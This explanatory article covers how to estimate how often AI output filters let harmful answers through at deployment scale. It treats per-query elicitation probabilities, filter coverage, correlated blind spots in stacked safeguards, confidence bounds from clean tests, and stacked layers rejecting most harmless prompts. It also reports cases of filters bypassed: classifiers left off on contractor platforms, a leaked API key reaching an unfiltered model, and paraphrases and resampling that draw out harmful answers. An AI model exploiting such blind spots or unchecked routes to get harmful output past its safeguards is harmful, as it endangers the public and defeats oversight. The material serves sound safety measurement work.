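# Estimating How Often AI Output Filters Fail at Deployment Scale

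## What a residual failure rate is and why scale makes it hard to know

Many AI services use a second program to check a language model's answer before the user sees it. This program, usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful text, blocks answers that look dangerous. Engineers call it an output filter, a guardrail or a classifier, and the whole arrangement is a generate-then-filter pipeline. Sometimes the filter misses a harmful answer and the user reads it. The residual failure rate is the share of all queries for which this happens.

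Large services handle so many queries that even a tiny failure rate matters. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and about 700 million people used it every week. In November 2026 Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). Safety tests are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would almost certainly not show up in such a test, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it would happen about 2,500 times.

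### From query to released answer

When a user sends a query, the model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability. The filter reads the answer and computes a score, typically between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. If the score reaches a threshold the operator set in advance, the pipeline blocks the answer and the user sees a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the answer.

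*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a pipeline close to this bare form. A guardrail called Jev first scores the query. The pipeline blocks the query immediately if the score is high and lets the model answer with no further check if it is low. For scores in between, the model writes an answer, and Jev scores that answer without the question as input. The pipeline blocks the answer if it scores 0.50 or above.

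Commercial pipelines can be more elaborate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers read the answer in batches while the model is still writing, along with the user's query, because some answers look innocent without it. A classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more compute. In one version, about 10% of traffic went to the second classifier, and only that classifier could block it.

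A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs according to how often harmless answers would be stopped. In their early comparisons, they chose thresholds at which the classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That flag rate includes both correct and mistaken flags, but it gives no information about the harmful answers the filter missed, which are what the residual failure rate measures.

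### The same query, asked again

A language model chooses its words at random, so the same query can produce different answers. A model can refuse a request a thousand times and comply on the next try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common this is by giving five safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks or disguises added. When the models always chose the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models running without a filter, so the percentages don't carry over to a large commercial service, but there too,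 one harmless answer is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it departs from its most probable words, does not eliminate failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly sampled replies to the same prompts from Gemma-3N-E4B, a small Google model, and counted any reply that was not both safe and coherent as a failure. The failure rate was about 7.6% at a temperature of one and still about 5.5% at zero.

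Jones and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each query. The elicitation probability of a query x is the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful:

p_model(x) = P(the answer to x is harmful)

That is a property of the model alone. For the pipeline the answer must also get past the filter:

p_pipeline(x) = P(the answer to x is harmful, and its filter score is below the threshold)

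The pipeline's elicitation probability for a query x is the model's probability of answering x harmfully, multiplied by the share of those harmful answers that the filter misses. If the model answers a query harmfully once in 1,000 tries, and the filter misses one in 100 of those answers, the pipeline's probability for that query is one in 100,000. Both factors vary from query to query, often together, so multiplying their overall averages can give a badly wrong result.

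### Average, worst query and aggregate

A service handles many queries, each with its own elicitation probability. There are several ways to summarize these probabilities in one number, and people often confuse the results. In the formulas below, p(x) is the elicitation probability for query x, measured either for the model alone, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments, or for the whole pipeline.

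The average residual failure rate is the mean of the pipeline's elicitation probability over the queries that the service receives:

e = average of p_pipeline(x)

The residual failure rate is the number to use for decisions that depend on how many failures get through, such as choosing between two filters, judging whether last month's update helped, or planning for how many incidents a response team should expect.

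Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries:

max of p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ)

Anyone can copy a query that gets past the filter nine times in ten. A developer who knew that such a query was likely to turn up among the first ten million would have reason to look for it and patch the weakness before release.

Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces a harmful answer:

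1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

The residual failure rate matters for harms so severe that one failure is too many, so it is relevant to deciding whether to release a system at all or to leave out a capability.

Two imaginary services show how much these measures can differ. Each handles the same million queries every day. In service A, every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In service B, one particular query always yields a harmful answer and the rest never do. The average rate is one in a million for both. Worst-query risk is one in a million for A and 100% for B. Aggregate risk is about 63% a day for A and 100% for B. For a given average, aggregate risk is always lowest when all queries have the same elicitation probability. The operator of B can find the bad query and fix it, while the operator of A has no single query to fix and needs a better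 model or a better filter. In experiments, Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high even when, as in A, no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose queries are independent random draws from some population, and the pipeline answers each one once. Then each draw fails with probability e, even if some queries in the population are more likely to fail than others. The expected number of failures among n queries is ne, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is very nearly 1 − exp(−ne) for small e.

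| Failure probability per query | Queries a day | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| One in a million | 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |
| One in a billion | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 1 | 63% |

With an expected count of one failure a day, about 37% of days have no failure, another 37% have one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. The 63% chance of at least one failure surprises people, who tend to read "one expected failure a day" as "a failure every day". Angell and colleagues make this mistake in a footnote, where they replace the chance of at least one failure with the product ne and get 1. This approximation is accurate only when ne is far below one. The chance of a failure also grows with time, as it does with traffic. A service with a failure rate of one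 in a billion and a million queries a day will almost certainly have no failures on any given day, but its chance of at least one over a year is about 31%.

The same formula gives the chance that the test shows at least one failure. With 5,000 queries drawn from the same population as the traffic, that chance is 0.5% if the true failure rate is one in a million and 0.0005% if it is one in a billion. The test would almost always show no failures for either pipeline, even though at a billion queries a day the first would produce about 1,000 harmful answers daily and the second about one.

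The expected count is right even if failures are linked to one another, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes they are independent. If failures cluster, for example because a phrasing that gets past the filter has spread on a forum, more days have none and a few days have very many. Broadwater uses the expected count to estimate incidents at deployment from test results, and presents it as a first-order approximation that leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behaviour.

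### Whose queries

Because e is an average over a population of queries, a failure rate has no definite meaning unless its population is stated. At least three populations need separate figures.

Ordinary users seldom want anything harmful, so the failures in their conversations are mostly accidents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often such failures will occur. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. At a billion turns a day, that would be 86,000 violations daily. This estimate covers the model's replies before OpenAI's other safeguards are applied, so it is not a residual failure rate.

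Other people ask for harm openly, and the StrongREJECT requests imitate them. Wording matters even for these requests. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase each request 25 times without adversarial intent, and estimated the elicitation probability of every version. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million in the original wording to 19% in the worst paraphrase. A benchmark with one wording per request is therefore a poor guide to what many people asking for the same thing would get.

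Attackers who adapt read each refusal and change their next attempt, so their queries are not draws from a fixed population. Developers recruit red-teamers to attack a system before real attackers do. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues count the "high-risk vulnerabilities" that red-teamers found, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against Anthropic's older filters, and one in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, against the final system. Multiplying the final system's rate by a billion queries a day would give a meaningless figure of 5,000 failures, because ordinary users are not attacking the system and an attacker who has found one working method can reuse it.

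Real traffic mixes these populations, so the overall failure rate is the average of their rates, weighted by their shares of traffic. A small group can dominate that average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary queries fail once in 100 million, that one query in 10,000 is a plain request for harm, and that those requests fail once in 1,000. The plain requests then add one failure per 10 million queries, ten times as many as all other queries combined. If their share doubles after a news event, the overall rate nearly doubles even though the model and the filter haven't changed.

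Error rates on test sets made of hard cases can also mislead. The GPT-5.6 card reports scores on prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had handled them badly, and OpenAI warns there that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI calls the replay method behind the harassment forecast *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that this method predicted misbehaviour after release better than baselines built from adversarially selected conversations. Hard cases are still useful, and OpenAI considers traditional evaluations the better tool for rare but severe risks, since a sample of everyday traffic may contain no example of them. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from small tests to rarer queries using extreme value statistics (the theory of how the largest values in a sample grow with its size).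 They assume that the test and the deployment draw on the same population and that attackers do not adapt.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

Every figure so far depends on a judge, a person or more often another language model, that decides which answers to count as harmful when measuring failures. The judge's job resembles the filter's, but the two must be separate. If a developer used the filter as the judge, at the same threshold, the measured residual failure rate would always be zero, because the filter has already passed every answer that reached a user.

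Researchers measure harmful output in different ways. Angell and colleagues had a model grade answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each target question, and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of saying the same thing.

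Broadwater's data, which include 9,000 answers from each of two models at temperature zero, show most clearly how much the definition of failure matters. When only harmful answers count as failures, Gemma fails 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B fails 1.3% of the time. When answers that merely fail to refuse also count, the rates are 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well leaves Gemma's rate unchanged and raises GPT-OSS's to 7.8%. Depending on the definition, Gemma's failure rate on the same answers is about 4, 11 or 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS.

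Judges also make plain mistakes, and when failures are rare, these mistakes can outnumber the real failures. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as a failure will report about 100 failures per million queries for a pipeline that really has one. OpenAI cautions alongside its forecasts that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours.

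## How failures of the model, the filter and its coverage combine

A harmful answer can reach a user because the filter checked it and wrongly passed it, or because the filter never ran. A filter might not run because of a server fault, for example, or an exemption for a trusted customer. A filter's coverage is the share of queries whose answers it checks, and poor coverage can cancel out the benefit of a very accurate filter.

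### The decomposition

On a covered query, the user sees a harmful answer only if the model writes one and the filter misses it. On an uncovered query, it is enough for the model to write one. Weighting each chance by its share of the queries gives the residual failure rate:

e = c × h_cov × m + (1 − c) × h_unc

Here c is the share of queries the filter covers, h_cov and h_unc are the probabilities that the model answers covered and uncovered queries harmfully, and m is the filter's miss rate.

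Suppose the model answers one query in 10,000 harmfully, whether or not the filter checks the answer, and the filter misses 1% of the harmful answers it checks. With full coverage, one query in a million ends in a failure. If 1% of queries bypass the filter, the failure rate roughly doubles, to two in a million. Reducing the filter's miss rate to 0.1% would then cut total failures by only 45%, because about nine-tenths of the remaining failures would come from queries that bypass the filter.

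When the model is equally likely to fail on queries the filter covers and queries it doesn't, uncovered traffic causes most of the failures once its share of all traffic exceeds roughly the filter's miss rate. An operator whose filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000 therefore needs to know whether the filter covers the last 0.1% of its traffic.

### The miss rate depends on what the model writes

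The m in the formula is the miss rate on the harmful answers that this model writes in this traffic. If m(x) is the share of harmful answers to query x that the filter misses, then over the covered queries

m = average of [p_model(x) × m(x)] ÷ average of p_model(x)

A query counts more the more often the model answers it harmfully, so queries that the model nearly always refuses hardly count. In a benchmark of harmful texts, the weights instead depend on the mixture its compilers chose.

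A miss rate measured before a model is retrained can be far too low afterwards. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 harmful answers a day, 900 blunt and 100 subtle. The filter misses 1% of the blunt ones and 20% of the subtle ones, so 29 get through and the miss rate is 2.9%. New safety training then removes 90% of the blunt answers and none of the subtle ones. The model now writes 190 harmful answers a day, and about 21 get through. Harmful answers have fallen by 81% but failures by only 28%, because the unchanged filter now misses 11% of harmful answers. Multiplying the new count by the old miss rate would have predicted between five and six failures a day.

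Measured block rates also vary with the model and the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put several safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training. One safeguard, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests, 22% of the same requests after one automated attack had altered them, and none after another. When they retrained the probe for Llama-2-7b-chat, a more cautious model, it blocked 94%, 93% and 49% in the same three conditions. A separate 8-billion-parameter guard model blocked 96% to 98% in all six conditions, but under a further kind of attack, harmful answers got past it for 19% of requests, compared with 3% before.

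### Two layers with the same blind spot

Developers often stack several safeguards so that if one fails, another may hold, a principle called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is the product of their miss rates. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with assumed numbers. If a model refuses 60% of some class of attack, a filter on the query stops 70%, and a filter on the answer stops 50%, then 6% get past all three. They add that the real figure may be worse, for instance if neither filter can read Telugu written in Latin letters, because both will then miss the same texts.

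Some attacks are harder to recognise than others, and this alone invalidates the product rule. For example, two layers might each miss 6% of easy attacks and 86% of hard ones, with errors that are independent within each group.

| Attacks | Share of all attacks | One layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 6% | 0.36% |
| Hard | 5% | 86% | 74% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 4.0% |

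Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 1%. In fact, both miss 4%, and more than nine-tenths of those attacks are hard ones. An attack that one layer misses is probably hard, so the other layer has a 40% chance of missing it too. Adding a third layer of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate only to 3.2%, compared with the 0.1% that the product rule predicts.

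Reliability researchers worked this out for software in the 1980s. Airlines and nuclear plants wanted to run several independently written programs side by side, in the hope that they would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee gave each input a difficulty, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it, and showed that for two programs

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

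The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the example it is 3.04 percentage points. Adding this to the 1% from the product rule gives 4.04%, which rounds to the table's figure. This increase can arise even if the programmers never talked to each other or copied each other's mistakes.

Littlewood and Miller then allowed for programs built by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose the two filters have separate blind spots, each covering a different 5% of attacks. Each filter still misses 10% of attacks overall, but only 0.84% get past both, compared with 1% if the filters failed independently. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes independent failure as only one possibility, and probably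 an unlikely one, and notes that correlations can be positive or negative in practice.

### How correlated AI safety checks are

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same actions. These checks inspect an action, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. The test set had 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models used as checks each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, they would have overlapped on 1.1% of the actions, but they overlapped on 5.2%, or 29 actions. A list of 174 text patterns, with no language model involved, missed 13.4%. Its misses overlapped with those of one of the language models on 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent.

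Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers, meaning the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates)

For the easy-and-hard example above, n is about 1.4. Under the stricter of Yang's two scoring rules, n was between 1.2 and 1.4 for pairs of language models, and between 1.9 and 2.1 for the pattern list combined with one language model. Pairing models from different companies did not raise n, which was 1.26 for a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

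The evidence does not establish that every pipeline needs a list of text patterns. The list missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-security cases it was not designed for, and a layer that misses half of all dangerous actions adds little protection however independent it is. On a dataset from another team, pairs of checks that included the list were about midway between complete overlap and independence. In these tests, nobody was trying to get past the checks. Yang reports finding no detectable correlation between the list and the language models, but says this does not establish independence.

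A layer's accuracy when tested alone also does not reliably predict how much it adds to the other layers. Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern list, which cut the list's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter scoring. The new rules caught no dangerous action that a group of three language models had let through, since those models already caught nearly everything the new rules did.

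Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of layers under attack. Without the guard model, the six remaining layers let harmful answers through for 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six on its own. They had predicted 47% by testing each layer separately and counting the requests on which all six failed. That method already accounts for overlap between layers, yet the predicted improvement over the best single layer was more than twice the actual one. Much of the overlap arose because some requests drew harmful answers more easily than others. Adjusting for how easily each request did so from the unprotected model removed 71% of the association between layers on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. Yang's estimates of the part due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured, so neither study establishes how much of the overlap has other causes.

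Studies of AI-written programs also find correlated failures, although they test code rather than filters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that majority voting gave less than half the reliability gain that independence would give. Mixing different models worked better than sampling one model repeatedly, which is more encouraging than Yang's result for vendors. However, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that holds for safety classifiers, replacing two weak filters with two strong ones will lower each filter's miss rate but raise the correlation between their misses. An estimate of a stack's miss rate is therefore reliable only if it is measured on the whole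 stack.

More layers also reject more harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together rejected 83 of 100 harmless prompts, though no single one rejected more than 39.

All these calculations assume that any layer can block an answer by itself. In Anthropic's two-stage pipeline, only the second classifier can block, and only answers that the first has flagged, so a harmful answer gets through if either one misses it. If each classifier missed 10% independently, 19% would get through. With the easy and hard attacks of the table, it would be 16%, because the two classifiers would miss more of the same answers. Such a pipeline therefore needs a first classifier with a low threshold for flagging and a second that distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more precisely.

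### Eleven months without the filter

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same component. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the classic example is two backup pumps that share one power supply. Two independent filters that each miss 1% of harmful answers would together miss one in 10,000. If a single setting turns both filters off for one query in 1,000, they would together miss about eleven in 10,000, and improving either filter would barely lower that rate.

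The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's models, disclosed a failure of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. According to the report's figures, as given in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

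The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the affected traffic never reached the people and programs that review suspicious conversations. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without any screening that would have stopped someone seeking a weapon. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

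After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible uses for both good and harm, and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

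This is decent evidence that nobody used the platforms for a long, open attempt to build a weapon. It is weaker evidence about subtler misuse, because the scan is itself a classifier with a miss rate. If the scan caught 80% of dangerous conversations and there had been exactly one, the chance of missing it would have been one in five. Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many flags were false alarms, but measuring the miss rate would take a set of conversations already known to be dangerous. The red-teaming sessions could have served for this, but The Next Web gives only the number the scan flagged, not the number it should have flagged. The scan also covered only what people wrote, not what the model answered, so it could have missed a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question.

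Even a perfect scan would only estimate h_unc for those 50,000 contractors who happened to have access in those eleven months. An attacker who had taken a job with a vendor would have changed that number at once. A scan also comes too late to block anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another search, for models that had reached the open internet. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and in August found an incident that dated from January.

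An earlier *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of Anthropic's models helping someone produce known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It listed the classifiers among the protections and described how bug bounties and red-teaming tested them. The gap was already open at the time. Anthropic now puts the February risk one step higher, at low, and admits that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The bug bounties and red-teaming had measured m, but the error was in c. Anthropic adds that finding this gap makes it more likely that others like it exist.

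Anthropic had already learned of another route around the filter on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. That model ran for about two weeks without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

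### Exemptions, outages and substitutions

Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. According to its February assessment, Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after vetting them by hand. A plausible example is a vaccine laboratory whose ordinary questions a biological filter would keep blocking. Such users are few, but h_unc can be far higher for them than for the public. If one query in 10,000 came from exempt users and the model gave one in 100 of those queries an answer that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, exemptions would add one such answer per million queries, as many as the filter let through in the first example. Whether these answers count as failures depends on the definition, since the operator chose to release them. Reporting them separately avoids that dispute and also shows when the list of exempt users grows.

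Outages are accidental, and their effect depends on what the pipeline does when the filter fails to respond. It can withhold the answer, which annoys the user but adds no risk, or release it unchecked. A filter that is down 0.1% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If the pipeline releases unchecked answers during those hours, failures rise by about 10% when the filter's miss rate is 1%, and they double when it is 0.1%. These figures assume that outages are spread evenly over the traffic. Outages caused by heavy load happen when traffic is highest, so an operator should count unchecked queries rather than hours. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that generative systems under load tend to degrade silently, for example by switching to a smaller model, and recommend designing them to fail visibly to the user.

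Even a filter that runs on every query may not be the filter that the developer tested. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus as a checker and got an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in each call's record naming the model that had answered. The switch affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one dataset and 32% in another. A change of version can greatly alter a filter's error rates. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. However, Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Differences in how Yang ran the two tests may explain part of these gaps.

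Yang's checkers could also refer an action to a human reviewer. One checker missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The higher rate applies to a pipeline where nobody reviews the referrals.

### Testing coverage

A filter's log doesn't record answers that never reached the filter. To count them, an operator has to compare the number of answers the model generated with the number of verdicts the filter returned, for each route to the model (the app, the API, cloud resellers, contractor platforms, internal tools). The difference is the uncovered traffic. The two counts must come from separate systems. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one flag disabled both blocking and logging, so a comparison based on those logs would have shown no gap.

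In a consistency test, the developer programs the filter to block a harmless test phrase and regularly sends that phrase through every route, much as antivirus companies use a harmless test file to check that their scanners are switched on. If the filter is off for all traffic, as it was for the contractors, a single message reveals it. If the filter instead skips one query in 1,000 at random, the developer needs about 3,000 test messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one get through. The developer can also send identical sample answers through every route and compare the filter's scores. A difference may mean that one route uses an outdated version of the filter or leaves out part of the conversation.

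This works only if the list of routes is complete, and Anthropic's February assessment left out the contractor platforms. Anthropic says it published the case partly so that other developers would look for the same gap in their own systems. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable.

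## What can be concluded from a test with few or no failures

Suppose a developer sends 5,000 queries through a pipeline and no harmful answer comes out. The residual failure rate could be one in a billion, one in a million or even one in 10,000, because a clean test would be unsurprising in each case. The rate is very unlikely to be one in 100. A clean test can therefore rule out failure rates above a certain level, and that level falls as the test gets larger.

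### Upper bounds from counts

The simplest model treats every query as an independent trial that fails with the same probability e. The number of failures k in n trials then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The exact method for turning a count into a bound carries the names of the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. Their 95% upper bound is the value of e at which a result of k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. For a clean test, this means solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

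e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Since none of the 5,000 queries produced a failure, the rule puts the failure rate below about six in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, a rate just under that bound would mean almost 600,000 failures daily.

Each failure in the test raises the bound, to 4.7/n for one failure, 7.8/n for three and 17/n for ten. (A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one, so its upper end for a clean test is 3.7/n.)

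| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 7.8 billion |

Here "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a result this good would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

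A pipeline can meet its target and still not pass the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the bound.

If the judge recognises only 80% of harmful answers, a test with no detected failures bounds the failure rate at 3.75/n instead of 3/n. The judge may also flag harmless answers by mistake, so someone has to read the flagged answers before concluding that the test found no failures.

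Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than the table suggests. Broadwater estimates that generating and judging 11,250 answers costs about 95 cents. At that price, three million answers would cost about $250 and three billion about $250,000, although using a large commercial model would cost far more. It is harder to find three million queries that count as independent trials.

### Prompts that share a template

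A quick way to build a large test set is to write templates and fill them in with different topics. If the filter misses one prompt from a template, it will probably miss others from the same template, so each additional prompt from that template provides less information than an unrelated one.

Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if all prompts from a template pass or fail together. With m prompts per template, the variance of the measured failure rate exceeds that of independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

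D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

To see why, suppose each outcome has variance v. The m outcomes contribute mv to the variance of their sum, and the correlations between them contribute another m(m − 1)rv. Dividing the total by mv gives D. The test is therefore equivalent to about n/D independent trials.

For 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, m is 100. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. A test with no failures then gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.03% for independent prompts. The 1.5% bound is the most cautious one for that correlation. It is right if each template either never fails or fails about half the time, and other patterns would give a lower bound.

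Adding more prompts from the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 templates and a correlation of 0.5, it can never exceed 200, even with ten million prompts. Writing new templates is more effective. If the 10,000 prompts came from 5,000 templates, two from each, the effective sample size would be about 6,700.

A test with no failures gives no information about r, because every outcome is the same. The developer can estimate r from an earlier test that had failures, perhaps of a weaker filter, and hope that r is similar for the current one. The cautious alternative is to set r to 1 and count templates instead of prompts.

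Repeated answers to one query form a cluster in the same way. In service A from the first section, where every query has the same elicitation probability, r is 0 and repeating a query is as informative as asking a new one. In service B, where one query always fails and the others never do, r is 1 and repeating a query gives no new information.

### A reliability test of repeated answers

Broadwater adapted a method that electronics makers use to expose weak components, treating each model answer as a reliability trial. The four models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma-3N-E4B, had no output filter. They answered 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety benchmark. In a shallow test, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero. In a deeper test, each answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5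 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

Gemma scored 0.978 in the shallow test and GPT-OSS 0.989, where 1 is a perfect score. The deeper test at temperature zero produced the broad failure rates given in the first section, 19.5% for Gemma and 7.8% for GPT-OSS. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences in reliability. They also miss prompts that fail only occasionally. After repeated sampling, all four models had fewer prompts with no failures.

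Depth does not explain the difference in averages, however, because asking each question more often makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Applying the shallow test's scoring rule to the deeper test's results gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. These differ from the reported scores by more than chance would explain, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as how they combined the scores for each prompt.

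Clustering also makes the study's estimates less precise. If Gemma's 9,000 answers at temperature zero were independent, the margin of error on its 19.5% would be about 0.8 percentage points. If a prompt always gave the same outcome, the answers would be only as informative as 90 independent trials, and the margin would be about 8 points. The actual margin is between these figures, probably nearer the second, because a model at temperature zero tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. Broadwater sensibly computes the confidence intervals for the temperature comparison by resampling whole prompts, not single answers. The estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Beyond that, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, and collecting more answers per prompt cannot reduce it.

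### What a clean record predicts

An operator may care more about the chance that the next million queries will produce no failures than about a bound on the failure rate. Calculating that chance requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the operator believed about the failure rate before the test. Bayes' theorem then updates the prior with the test results.

The uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next N are also clean is

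∫(1 − e)ⁿ⁺ᴺ de ÷ ∫(1 − e)ⁿ de = (n + 1) ÷ (n + N + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For N = n, this is about one half. For N = 1,000n, it is about one in a thousand. After 5,000 clean test queries, there is an even chance that the next 5,000 will be clean, but only a 0.1% chance that the next five million will be. A service with a billion queries a day handles five million in about seven minutes.

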